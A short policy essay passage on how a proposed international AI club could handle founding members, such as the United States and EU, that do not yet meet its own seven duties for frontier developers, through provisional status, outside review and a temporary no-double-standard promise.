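An AI club would have to decide at the start whether its founders must pass its own test. On a strict reading of the seven duties for frontier developers, the United States would fail unless state laws counted, and the EU would fall short because its duties to write and publish a safety framework are in a voluntary code. The club might never start if every founder had to pass first. But if it permanently exempted founders, a rejected applicant could fairly call the test a pretext, and the club would have a weak defence against a discrimination complaint at the WTO.

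The founders could start with provisional status and a deadline, perhaps two years, for passing review. They would be tempted to pass one another, so the experts who review them should come from countries outside the founding group. A founder that missed the deadline could lose its vote on new applicants. A threat to take away its other benefits would be much less credible if that founder were the United States, because the club would be cutting itself off from its main supplier of chip designs.

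Until the founders pass, the club could also promise not to reject any applicant for lacking a duty that a founder lacks. This would protect applicants from a double standard, but it would lower the entry requirements to those of the weakest founder on each duty. A country could then get in with rules weaker than any single founder's by combining the gaps of several. The promise should therefore expire on the same date as the founders' provisional status.
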